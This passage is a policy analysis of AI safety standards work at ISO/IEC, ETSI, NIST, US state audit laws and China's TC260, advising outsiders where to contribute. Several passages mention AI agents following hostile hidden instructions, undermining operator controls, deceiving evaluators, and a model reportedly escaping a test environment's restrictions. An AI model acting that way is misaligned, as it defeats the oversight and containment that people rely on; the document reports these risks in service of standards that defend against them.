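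SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to ballot both the functional safety requirements and the guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. If the ballots followed promptly, the 36-month limit ran out around July 2026, and even a one-year extension would end in July 2027. Unless the committee reset the time limit, most of both documents' content is probably settled. The oversight guidance also competes with a European standard, EN 18229-3, which the Commission is far more likely to cite.

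ISO/IEC 42007 is a guide for people who design certification schemes. A scheme sets out who checks a product, against which requirements and how often. For frontier models, the most important choice might be which changes cancel a certificate, because developers update their models often. A scheme could require a new assessment whenever a developer retrains the model or gives it access to new tools. The joint group on conformity assessment existed by November 2024, so the text is probably due for a final vote by late 2027.

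TS 25568 has the broadest subject but perhaps the weakest connection to law. Under SB 53, a developer could cite the specification's guidance on generative AI without changing its practices, and the defence in Texas law is narrow. The specification may be most useful as a source of wording for later standards.

### No project on frontier models or agents

Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of major SC 42 work has 13 entries, and none of their titles mentions frontier models, general-purpose models or agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). SC 42 had 48 projects under way, so a smaller project on these topics could be missing from the list. The closest earlier work is ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal for it in 2021 and published it in 2024, before agents were in wide use.

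Singapore's success with part 8 suggests that the first step in filling the gap is to find a national body willing to present a draft that other countries already like. For external evaluation, the best approach might be a short technical specification on evaluators' access, time and independence, since these are easier to agree on than a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

If members approved such a project in June 2027, the standard would be published in June 2029 on the 24-month track or June 2030 on the 36-month track. A European harmonised standard requested in January 2027 might arrive at about the same time. The international text would have no legal force in the EU on publication, but JTC 21 could use it as a starting point. The proposer also wouldn't have to wait for the Commission.

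### How a UK code became a European standard

ETSI can move much faster. Its standard on AI security began as a draft by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and became a European standard in less than 19 months.

| Date | Event | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2024 | DSIT asks for views on its draft code | 0 |
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the revised code | 8.6 |
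| 15 April 2025 | ETSI completes the code's successor, TS 104 223 | 11.0 |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 | 18.8 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards | 28.5 |

The adoption date comes from ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Some reports give a later date, such as CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* (2026), which gives 15 January 2026, the day ETSI announced the standard. A catalogue entry for ETSI's earlier specification is more misleading, because it lists the stage as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)". That label doesn't mean the Commission has cited the specification, because a technical specification cannot be a harmonised standard.

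ETSI moved quickly partly because DSIT brought it a nearly finished text. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports that 123 people and organisations commented on the draft, and that 83% to 90% of respondents supported each of its 12 principles. DSIT then added a principle on disposing of old models and data. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) already cited the planned ETSI specification by number when it was published, and ETSI completed the specification 74 days later.

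DSIT chose ETSI partly because its process is usually fast, and also because its standards are free and industry has a key role there. ETSI's committee could approve a technical specification itself, without a vote by national bodies. Only the later European standard needed that vote, and the process took three months, from 8 September to 8 December 2025.

Members had little to disagree about in the content. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on the UK code. No company stood to gain or lose a legal presumption, and ETSI didn't have to wait for the Commission to assess the text. JTC 21, by contrast, took almost 38 months from the Commission's first request to the approval of EN 18286.

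The same features limit what EN 304 223 can do. SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025) counted 72 requirements in the specification, but many leave the difficult decisions to the developer:

| Subject | What ETSI requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model | "Proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential | How strong an attacker the developer must resist |
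| Access to other systems | Only the permissions an AI system needs, after a risk assessment | Who approves them and how often to review them |
| Training environments | Separate environments with restricted access | Which technical controls to use |
| Security tests | A security assessment before release | Whether outsiders test, since this is only a recommendation |

The EU's code of practice is far more specific about theft than ETSI's EN 304 223, but the ETSI clause on permissions may be more valuable for agents. If a model that sorts invoices has no permission to send payments, neither a hacker nor the model's own error can make it send one. EN 304 223 applies this rule to all the AI systems it covers, not just those the AI Act classes as high-risk.

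DSIT meant the code to cover frontier AI, but only attacks on AI systems, not AI safety in general or attacks carried out with AI. The standard would do little about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Estonia's catalogue also links no directive or regulation to ETSI's text. The UK could require compliance with it through procurement or law. In January 2025 DSIT repeated a promise to legislate for the companies that build the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill. F should stay low until a law or a large customer refers to the standard.

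Outsiders had their best opportunity in this case before ETSI was involved. DSIT's open questions drew between 27 and 65 answers each, so a well-argued reply had little competition, and the department did change the text. By January 2025 the structure was fixed and the specification was weeks away. The nearest equivalent now may be TS 104 216, ETSI's companion document on how to check compliance. An expert could propose tests for it that make "proportionate" measurable, such as requiring a developer to show that no employee can copy a model's weights without another's approval.

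The case also shows that a government can set much of an international agenda by funding a good draft and a public consultation. A safety organisation could try the same with a sympathetic ministry, but a text on acceptable risk would probably take longer to pass than one on staff training and software updates.

### IEEE and ITU

IEEE and ITU both have liaison status with SC 42. IEEE's most useful contribution is probably its work on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the software testing series that part 2 of 42119 applies to AI. Industrial regulators may encounter IEEE's methods through it. But no regulator of frontier developers appears to rely on an IEEE standard for AI, and Cihon found none in regulation in 2019. IEEE P3419, on evaluating language models, overlaps with part 8 of 42119. An expert with time for only one should prefer the ISO text because at least one interested government supports it.

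Telecommunications regulators use ITU's recommendations, but its work on AI in networks has little bearing on how developers train frontier models. ITU would deserve more attention if a government proposed an ITU text on general-purpose AI. Such a text could count as an international standard under trade law, and the process would give a direct say to governments, many of which send no AI experts to SC 42.

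## United States guidelines and audit criteria

Most frontier developers are American, and the US texts that apply to them are seldom formal standards. More often, a federal agency writes a voluntary guideline, which gains force when another agency puts it in a contract or a state law refers to it. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which federal contracting rules now require contractors to implement. Courts may also use such guidelines. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, NIST's voluntary profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs.

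An outsider therefore usually has to influence a US text before anyone knows how much force it will have. But taking part is easy, because anyone can send comments directly to NIST without first persuading a national committee to forward them.

### NIST's centre for advanced AI

The part of NIST that works with frontier developers started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. NIST's newest drafts use "SI", so a search for "AI" may miss them.

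The centre also tests models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so its staff know from experience what access an evaluator needs. The centre is working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. If this work leads to contract terms, F will rise for the centre's guidelines.

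The centre's staffing is a weakness. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Anyone planning to spend weeks on a draft should first check who is still in charge of it.

An organisation can get closer to the drafting by joining NIST's AI consortium, which has included more than 280 companies, nonprofits and public bodies. One of its task groups covers chemical and biological security. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that NIST planned to review applications about twice a year from June 2026, so a second review may be near.

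The table lists the NIST projects with the most bearing on frontier developers.

| Project | Latest document | Comment period | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft on documentation | First public draft, July 2026 | Closed 16 September 2026 | A revision, possibly final, then a proposal to a standards body |
| Zero draft on testing | Outline, still without a full draft in July 2026 | NIST takes suggestions by email | First public draft |
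| Benchmark tests (AI 800-2) | First public draft, January 2026 | Closed 31 March 2026 | Revision |
| Custom evaluations (AI 200-2) | First public draft, 7 August 2026 | Closed 6 October 2026 | Revision |
| Uplift studies (SP 2400-801) | First public draft, 24 November 2026 | Open until 22 February 2027 | Revision |
| Misuse risk (AI 800-1) | Second public draft, January 2025 | Closed 15 March 2025 | Ask NIST whether it plans a final version |
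| Agent identity | Ten design principles, 27 October 2026 | Concept paper closed 2 April 2026 | Demonstrations and a practice guide |
| Agent security | Request for information, early 2026 | Closed 9 March 2026 | Voluntary guidelines |
| Data-centre security (SP 800-239) | First public draft, 2026 | Closed 25 September 2026 | Revision |

### Zero drafts

A "zero draft" is a nearly complete text that NIST writes with public input and then offers to a standards body as a proposal. This lets outsiders share in the proposer's advantage without joining a committee.

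The advantage ends when NIST hands the text over. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) says the agency expects to have no more influence over the finished standard than any other contributor to a national body. Someone who gets a clause into a zero draft should therefore ask a member of ANSI, which represents the US in ISO, to defend it later.

It is not yet clear whether the pilot saves time. NIST launched it in March 2025 and released the first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), almost 17 months later. If ISO accepts the text, it would then go through ISO's own 24- or 36-month track. The early work may shorten committee debate, but no zero draft has got far enough to test this.

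The documentation draft lists what developers should or could publish about their models and datasets. An expert could suggest adding one field for the results of dangerous-capability tests and another for who ran them. Since the text is guidance, a developer could leave both fields blank and still claim to follow it.

The testing draft is the better opportunity because most of it has not been written yet. It will offer a general framework for planning tests and will not prescribe particular methods. It therefore could not include a standard test of whether a model helps with weapons, but it could include a rule that testers state in advance what result would count as dangerous. The consortium has a task group for this draft.

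### Guidance on evaluation and misuse

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is probably the most valuable of these texts for severe risks, and it is open for comments until 22 February. "Uplift" means how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. In a typical study, one group of volunteers uses the model, another has only ordinary internet access, and the researchers compare their success.

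Small studies of this kind can be misleading. Suppose each group has 40 people, and 12 succeed with the model while 8 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 19 points. The model may give no help, or it may raise the success rate by almost 30 points. A company could truthfully report that it found "no statistically significant uplift", and most readers would think this meant the model was safe.

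The study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 20% to 30%. Anyone commenting should check whether the guidance requires evaluators to state the smallest uplift that would worry them and whether their study could have detected it. This requirement needs only a sentence or two, and an auditor could easily check it.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer marks, are much cheaper than human studies but narrower in what they measure. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, explains that they suit structured tasks with verifiable answers better than tasks involving people. A model that scores highly on a virology exam may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. A related NIST report, AI 800-3, tests a statistical method on 22 frontier models and finds that it often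 measures uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques.

The custom evaluation framework, AI 200-2, is less promising. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests around their own objectives. A developer that chose not to look for dangerous capabilities could presumably follow all four stages and miss them.

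NIST first published guidance on misuse risk in July 2024. It covers "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could also help someone cause serious harm, and in it NIST asks developers to consider misuse and model theft before release. On the same day NIST published its Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework with more than 200 suggested actions. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, notes that NIST concentrated on present risks partly because the science of measuring AI was immature. The defence in Texas law already refers to the profile, so even a modest addition on severe risks could have some legal effect as soon as NIST publishes it.

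SP 800-239, the draft on data centres, covers the buildings where developers train and run their models. The European cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems mostly leaves these out. Mondaq reports that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more obligations on data-centre operators than on model owners. This could leave a gap, because an operator can secure the building and the network while the developer still lets too many employees copy the model. The next version would be a good place to close this gap.

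### Agents and incidents

CAISI started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Much of the initiative is about helping agents from different companies work together, which has little to do with severe risks.

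The security work is more relevant. In NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the centre asked about hostile instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, and about agents that do damage without an attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. The answers will inform voluntary guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative could eventually influence procurement and the checks that companies run on their suppliers.

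A separate project covers agent identity, or how a computer system knows which agent is acting and for whom. Its concept paper drew more than 600 responses, so a single comment had far more competition than one on a typical European draft. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the principles NIST published in October. Agents should have minimal, temporary access that people can withdraw, and a record of their actions that they cannot alter. If an agent broke into another company's server, investigators could then trace what it did and who launched it. NIST concedes current technology does not fully meet every principle, and an expert with a working solution could offer it for the planned demonstrations.

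On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the US text that most closely addresses loss of control. Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents during training and evaluation in which an agent acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include notifying the government and confirming containment before agents resume work. They apply before a model reaches the market, a period most standards neglect.

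A consortium task group gave feedback on this text, which is a practical reason to join the consortium. Outsiders may soon get another chance to contribute, as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents as future work, along with possible new resources for model developers.

### Who writes the auditor's criteria?

An audit needs criteria for what to examine and what counts as a failure. If a law requires only that an independent auditor examine a company, the auditor has to set those criteria.

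California's governor signed two AI audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to be audited. From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling audits in California of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the agency that they have expertise in AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case but does not decide it.

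The agency must publish its criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The criteria determine who may audit, and the auditors propose the metrics and methods. For the basic tier, auditors file an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST.

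This matters because SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, lets each company write its own safety framework. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Any auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, but only an auditor with good methods of its own can tell whether the test would have detected that ability. As with evaluators under the EU's code of practice, the agency could require auditors to try their methods on a model with known dangerous abilities. A researcher could send the same draft requirement to the agency and the EU.

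Under SB 813, the agency must also avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier audits against similar requirements, after a gap analysis. Mondaq names ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework as candidates. This would give both texts a new legal role. But if the agency accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without adding requirements, a developer could gain some protection in court without any outsider checking for dangerous capabilities.

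California may go further. Governor Newsom gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise him on placing auditors inside frontier companies, having them verify safety frameworks, building a government-verified "kill switch", and extending incident reports to cover loss of control. He also brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the auditor registry opens, so auditors will need to check the order itself.

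Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which gives it more force than a voluntary scheme. Auditors will need their criteria during 2027, and California's may be the only detailed state criteria available by then. Work on the Californian text could therefore influence audits in both states, although Illinois may issue its own rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports more than on audits, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Someone who wants New York to adopt audit criteria should start with that office.

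Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to have controls over its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

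Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what is intended, so if it plans to monitor 1% of its agents' sessions for hacking attempts and does so, the control passes, even if an attack in the other 99% would go unnoticed.

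| Text | Who writes the criteria | By when |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | The state agency decides who qualifies; auditors supply the metrics and methods | 1 May 2027 for the agency's part |
| AB 1405 (California) | Auditors, with reference to existing standards | When they register, and by 2029 at the latest |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Auditors, unless the state issues rules | In time for audits in 2028 |
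| RAISE Act (New York) | The state's new oversight office, if it decides to issue any | No audit deadline; the Act applies from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | No date |

The Californian agency is the best target in this table for an outsider because it has a deadline, a public duty to publish and no settled method. The companies' meetings under the accord could affect more of the frontier, but an outsider would need one of the six companies to put a proposal forward.

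### Could federal law override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state laws conflicting with his policy. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, but Congress can override one, and a court can set one aside if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

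The threat hasn't stopped California, which passed its audit laws nine months later, but it should lower the persistence value of any work on state criteria. The accord adds to the uncertainty by suggesting that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress did so and overrode the states, auditors might have to check only the controls each company had chosen, and California's criteria would lose much of their value.

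Some state audits would probably survive the proposed federal law, because the 2025 order said that the law should not override state protections for children. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. These audits have little to do with severe risks, but they could give auditors experience in testing a model's behaviour.

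The federal government also has a channel for comments, the "Super Intelligence Force" that the president created in October to coordinate policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force will consult public interest groups as well as companies and publish a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around 1 February 2027. A two-page proposal that any federal audit law should set minimum criteria has a small chance of success, but would take only a day to write.

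### The network of government AI institutes

The centre at NIST belongs to an international network whose members include the UK, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it now presents its aim as better science for measuring advanced AI.

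In line with this aim, its joint tests were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so they are a poor guide to which models are safe. Institutes first tested the same Meta model in 2024, then compared how models behaved in different languages, and in 2025 tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

In her 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, Kristina Fort proposed a larger role for the institutes because they combine technical expertise with government authority and can bring companies and researchers together. She argued that they could contribute to formal standards through three parallel tracks: one for the countries that had signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, one that also included China, and one open to the whole world.

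Later events support her view of governments more than her plan for the institutes. Singapore's testing proposal, the UK's security code and NIST's zero drafts each came from a single government, and none of SC 42's liaison organisations is an AI safety institute.

A researcher with a good test method should therefore approach one institute whose country is active in SC 42, such as Singapore's or the UK's, instead of waiting for the network to agree on a draft. The network could still help by running the method in several countries, because a committee would find it harder to dismiss a test as immature if four laboratories had obtained similar results with it on the same model.

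## China's national AI safety standards

Unlike NIST, the committee that writes China's main AI safety standards works under the internet regulator that uses them. Its texts therefore matter to Chinese developers almost immediately, but foreigners have little say in them.

### How the texts gain force

A national standard whose number starts with GB is mandatory, while one that starts with GB/T is only recommended. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, explains that a recommended standard becomes a duty in practice once a regulator refers to it in enforcement. Several other kinds of text have less formal status:

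| Type | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GB | Mandatory | GB 45438, on labelling AI-generated content |
| GB/T | Recommended | GB/T 45654, on the safety of generative AI services |
| GB/Z | Guidance | GB/Z 185, on the identity of AI agents |
| Committee documents and practice guides | Voluntary, but often the first version of a standard | A January 2026 draft guide on the security of AI applications |
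| Framework | Guidance that later standards build on | *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* |

Registration ties China's generative AI standards to the law. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public may have to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the full text of GB/T 45654, lists support for filing and registration as one of its purposes. A developer could treat the standard as voluntary, but it would then be filing with the CAC without meeting the requirements written for that filing.

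The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that these duties depend on whether a company serves the public in mainland China. If it does, regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. The duties probably wouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory or offers only abroad.

GB/T 45654 took about 18 months to write. A preliminary draft appeared in October 2023, and TC260 finished it in February 2024 as a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A draft national standard followed in May 2024. China issued the final version in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes even the early draft as a supporting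 document for the Interim Measures, so companies had reason to study the text long before it became a national standard.

### Who writes them

The main committee is TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body and places it under the CAC. The industry ministry has a think tank, CAICT, which the newsletter *AI Safety in China* describes as central to national AI standards and safety evaluations.

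GB/T 45654 lists 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. The others are universities and state bodies, such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no subsidiaries of foreign technology companies. Chinese developers are thus much more involved in writing their national standards than OpenAI is in the work of ISO and IEC.

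The standard also lists its individual drafters, which JTC 21's drafts don't. The first three are Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting, who also head the list in the January 2026 draft guide from TC260's secretariat. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is the first organisation listed in both texts. These names are probably the best starting point for finding out who actually writes the documents.

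### The three frameworks

TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework every September, in Chinese and English. Each edition has dealt more directly with severe risks:

| Version | Date | What it added on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | The possibility that future AI obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; a principle of preventing loss of control |
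| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | AI that improves itself, deceives evaluators or breaks out of test environments; an appendix on agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. According to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the second edition added the risk that AI might make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence and then seek power. As countermeasures, it proposed that developers keep sensitive data on weapons out of training and that "circuit breakers" let people stop a system in extreme situations.

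TC260 asks in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) whether AI could advance faster than humans can predict and control. The committee wrote the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Zhao notes that TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but that the framework is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no right of access.

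The frameworks are still worth influencing because standards follow them quickly. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect later in 2025. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. A researcher with a proposal on loss of control should therefore try to get it into the framework before the drafting groups form.

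Not every risk in the framework will lead to a standard. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They also found the proposed remedy for risks from open models unsatisfying because it amounted to a call for stronger assessments. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* notes that version 3.0 lists foreign export controls that disrupt supply chains as a safety risk. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, which helps explain why one document covers such different subjects.

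### Tests with pass marks

GB/T 45654 goes further than most international AI standards because it sets numbers that an assessor can check:

| What the assessor examines | Minimum test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
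| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | At least 90% acceptable |

The 31 risks include political subversion, discrimination, unfair competition, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. They also include promotion of terrorism, but not cyberattacks, loss of control or help with making weapons, so a model could pass the test and still be able to guide someone through making a pathogen.

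Adding weapons as a 32nd risk would not fix this, because one pass mark covers all the questions together. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, an assessment uses 1,000 questions. For some risks, the standard requires only 20 questions in the bank, so a random draw of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all ten could still score 99%. An expert who wanted the test to catch such a model would have to propose a separate pass mark for the most severe risks.

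Some features of the test are worth copying elsewhere. The 90% requirement applies to the model's original output, so a company can't meet it by adding a filter to a dangerous model. The standard also calls for two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse to answer and one of questions it should not refuse. Without the second bank, a model could do well by refusing everything. A Western test for biological risk could use the same design, with ordinary biology questions in the second bank.

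Developers must update all these question banks at least once a month. The standard fixes how much testing a company must do but lets the questions change, which partly answers the objection that early standards freeze immature methods. Changing the questions also gives the company more control over how hard its own test is.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. Publishing the share of companies that fail their first assessment would help show whether it can.

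### Agents and loss of control

China's next important AI standard may be a mandatory one on the safety of AI agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that drafting has begun. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, calls it the first of its kind in the world. If it included requirements on shutting down agents or keeping them inside test environments, it could do more to prevent loss of control than anything ISO or NIST is writing.

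Two existing texts suggest what it might contain. In May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The appendix on agents in Framework 3.0 is more specific. As OhmyNews describes it, each agent should have its own identity and only the access it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. A company that retires an agent should cancel the agent's credentials and remove any of its processes still running. NIST's October principles for agent identity are very similar, so the two countries' experts seem to agree on at least part of the solution.

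Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. Another expert described a planned system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Foreign researchers with reliable tests for safeguards could offer something Chinese officials have publicly said they need.

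### Importance and access

These standards have high force and wide reach among Chinese developers. They also have influence abroad, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. The safety training a developer does to pass GB/T 45654 stays in the downloaded model unless someone removes it, but the developer's keyword filters are not part of the download. The models are capable enough for their safety training to matter. Prothom Alo reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment this summer.

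GB/T 45654 currently does little about severe risks. It requires companies to separate a model's training environment from the one where users run it, which could make theft harder, and to check models for backdoors. Chinese standards matter mainly because of what the agent standard and the successors to GB/T 45654 could add.

Access is much worse. China's Foreign Investment Law promises foreign-invested companies an equal part in standards work, but the drafting list of GB/T 45654 suggests that foreign technology companies had little or no direct role. A safety organisation without a Chinese office has even less chance of a seat. It has four other options:

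- **Comment on drafts.** TC260 published its January guide for comment, and GB/T 45654 changed between drafts, although it is unclear whose comments caused this. A comment needs to be in Chinese.
- **Work with Chinese researchers.** *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes an author from Concordia AI alongside researchers from Oxford, MIT and Stanford. A Chinese co-author may be able to put the findings before a drafting group.
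- **Exchange test methods.** The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA, a network launched in February 2025, as China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a natural first contact for an institute that wants to run the same test in both countries.
- **Comment through a government.** World trade rules oblige countries to notify each other of many draft mandatory standards and to consider comments. This could apply to the agent standard, unless agents count as services.

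Joint research looks like the best of these options for most people, because it can start before a draft exists and doesn't require anyone in China to adopt a foreigner's wording. Some drafters may be receptive. In People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Wang Yingchun, a researcher in Shanghai, praised Framework 2.0 for aiming to keep AI under human control. One of the drafters of GB/T 45654 has the same name and is probably the same person.

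Industry bodies may also offer a slower way to influence standards. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told China National Radio's website (央广网) that these bodies can bring users and security companies together to write association standards, and even industry and national ones. A foreign company with customers in China could first test a clause in an association standard.

Following the work is easier than influencing it. The EU and its partners fund an expert in Beijing whose project, SESEC, publishes English summaries such as *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. CSET's translations are more complete but can be late. Its English version of GB/T 45654 is dated May 2026, almost seven months after the standard took effect.

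### Do the texts cross borders?

China wants its AI standards to be adopted internationally. An official guide to AI industry standards, translated by CSET, lists internationalisation as one of its aims, and a Chinese convenor runs one of SC 42's working groups. But no TC260 text on AI safety is publicly known to have become an SC 42 project. GB/T 45654 would be difficult to turn into one because its first category of risk is content that violates "socialist core values". Its testing design, such as the paired question banks, could be adopted abroad more easily than its list of risks.

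There is also little sign of borrowing in the other direction. GB/T 45654 has only one binding reference, to a Chinese vocabulary of information security, and takes its definition of a classification model from another Chinese standard. The drafters may still have considered foreign work, since the similarities on agents could come from reading the same research. But with so little sign of borrowing, improving an ISO text is an unreliable way to change Chinese practice, so the formula should give it little credit for persistence in China.

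### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, but he did not list technical standards.

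Later reports don't support OhmyNews's claim that the US and China had begun to design safety indicators and verification procedures. On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert. Three days later, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's record of their meeting was short and added little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

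The channel could still require a shared technical text. If an agent leaves its test environment but damages nothing, one government might send an alert and the other might not. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as a reportable incident and which facts to send, such as the model involved, what it gained access to and whether anyone has contained it. ISO/IEC 25870, SC 42's project on data for incident reports, would be a convenient place to record this, because both countries take part in the committee and neither would have to adopt the other's national standard.

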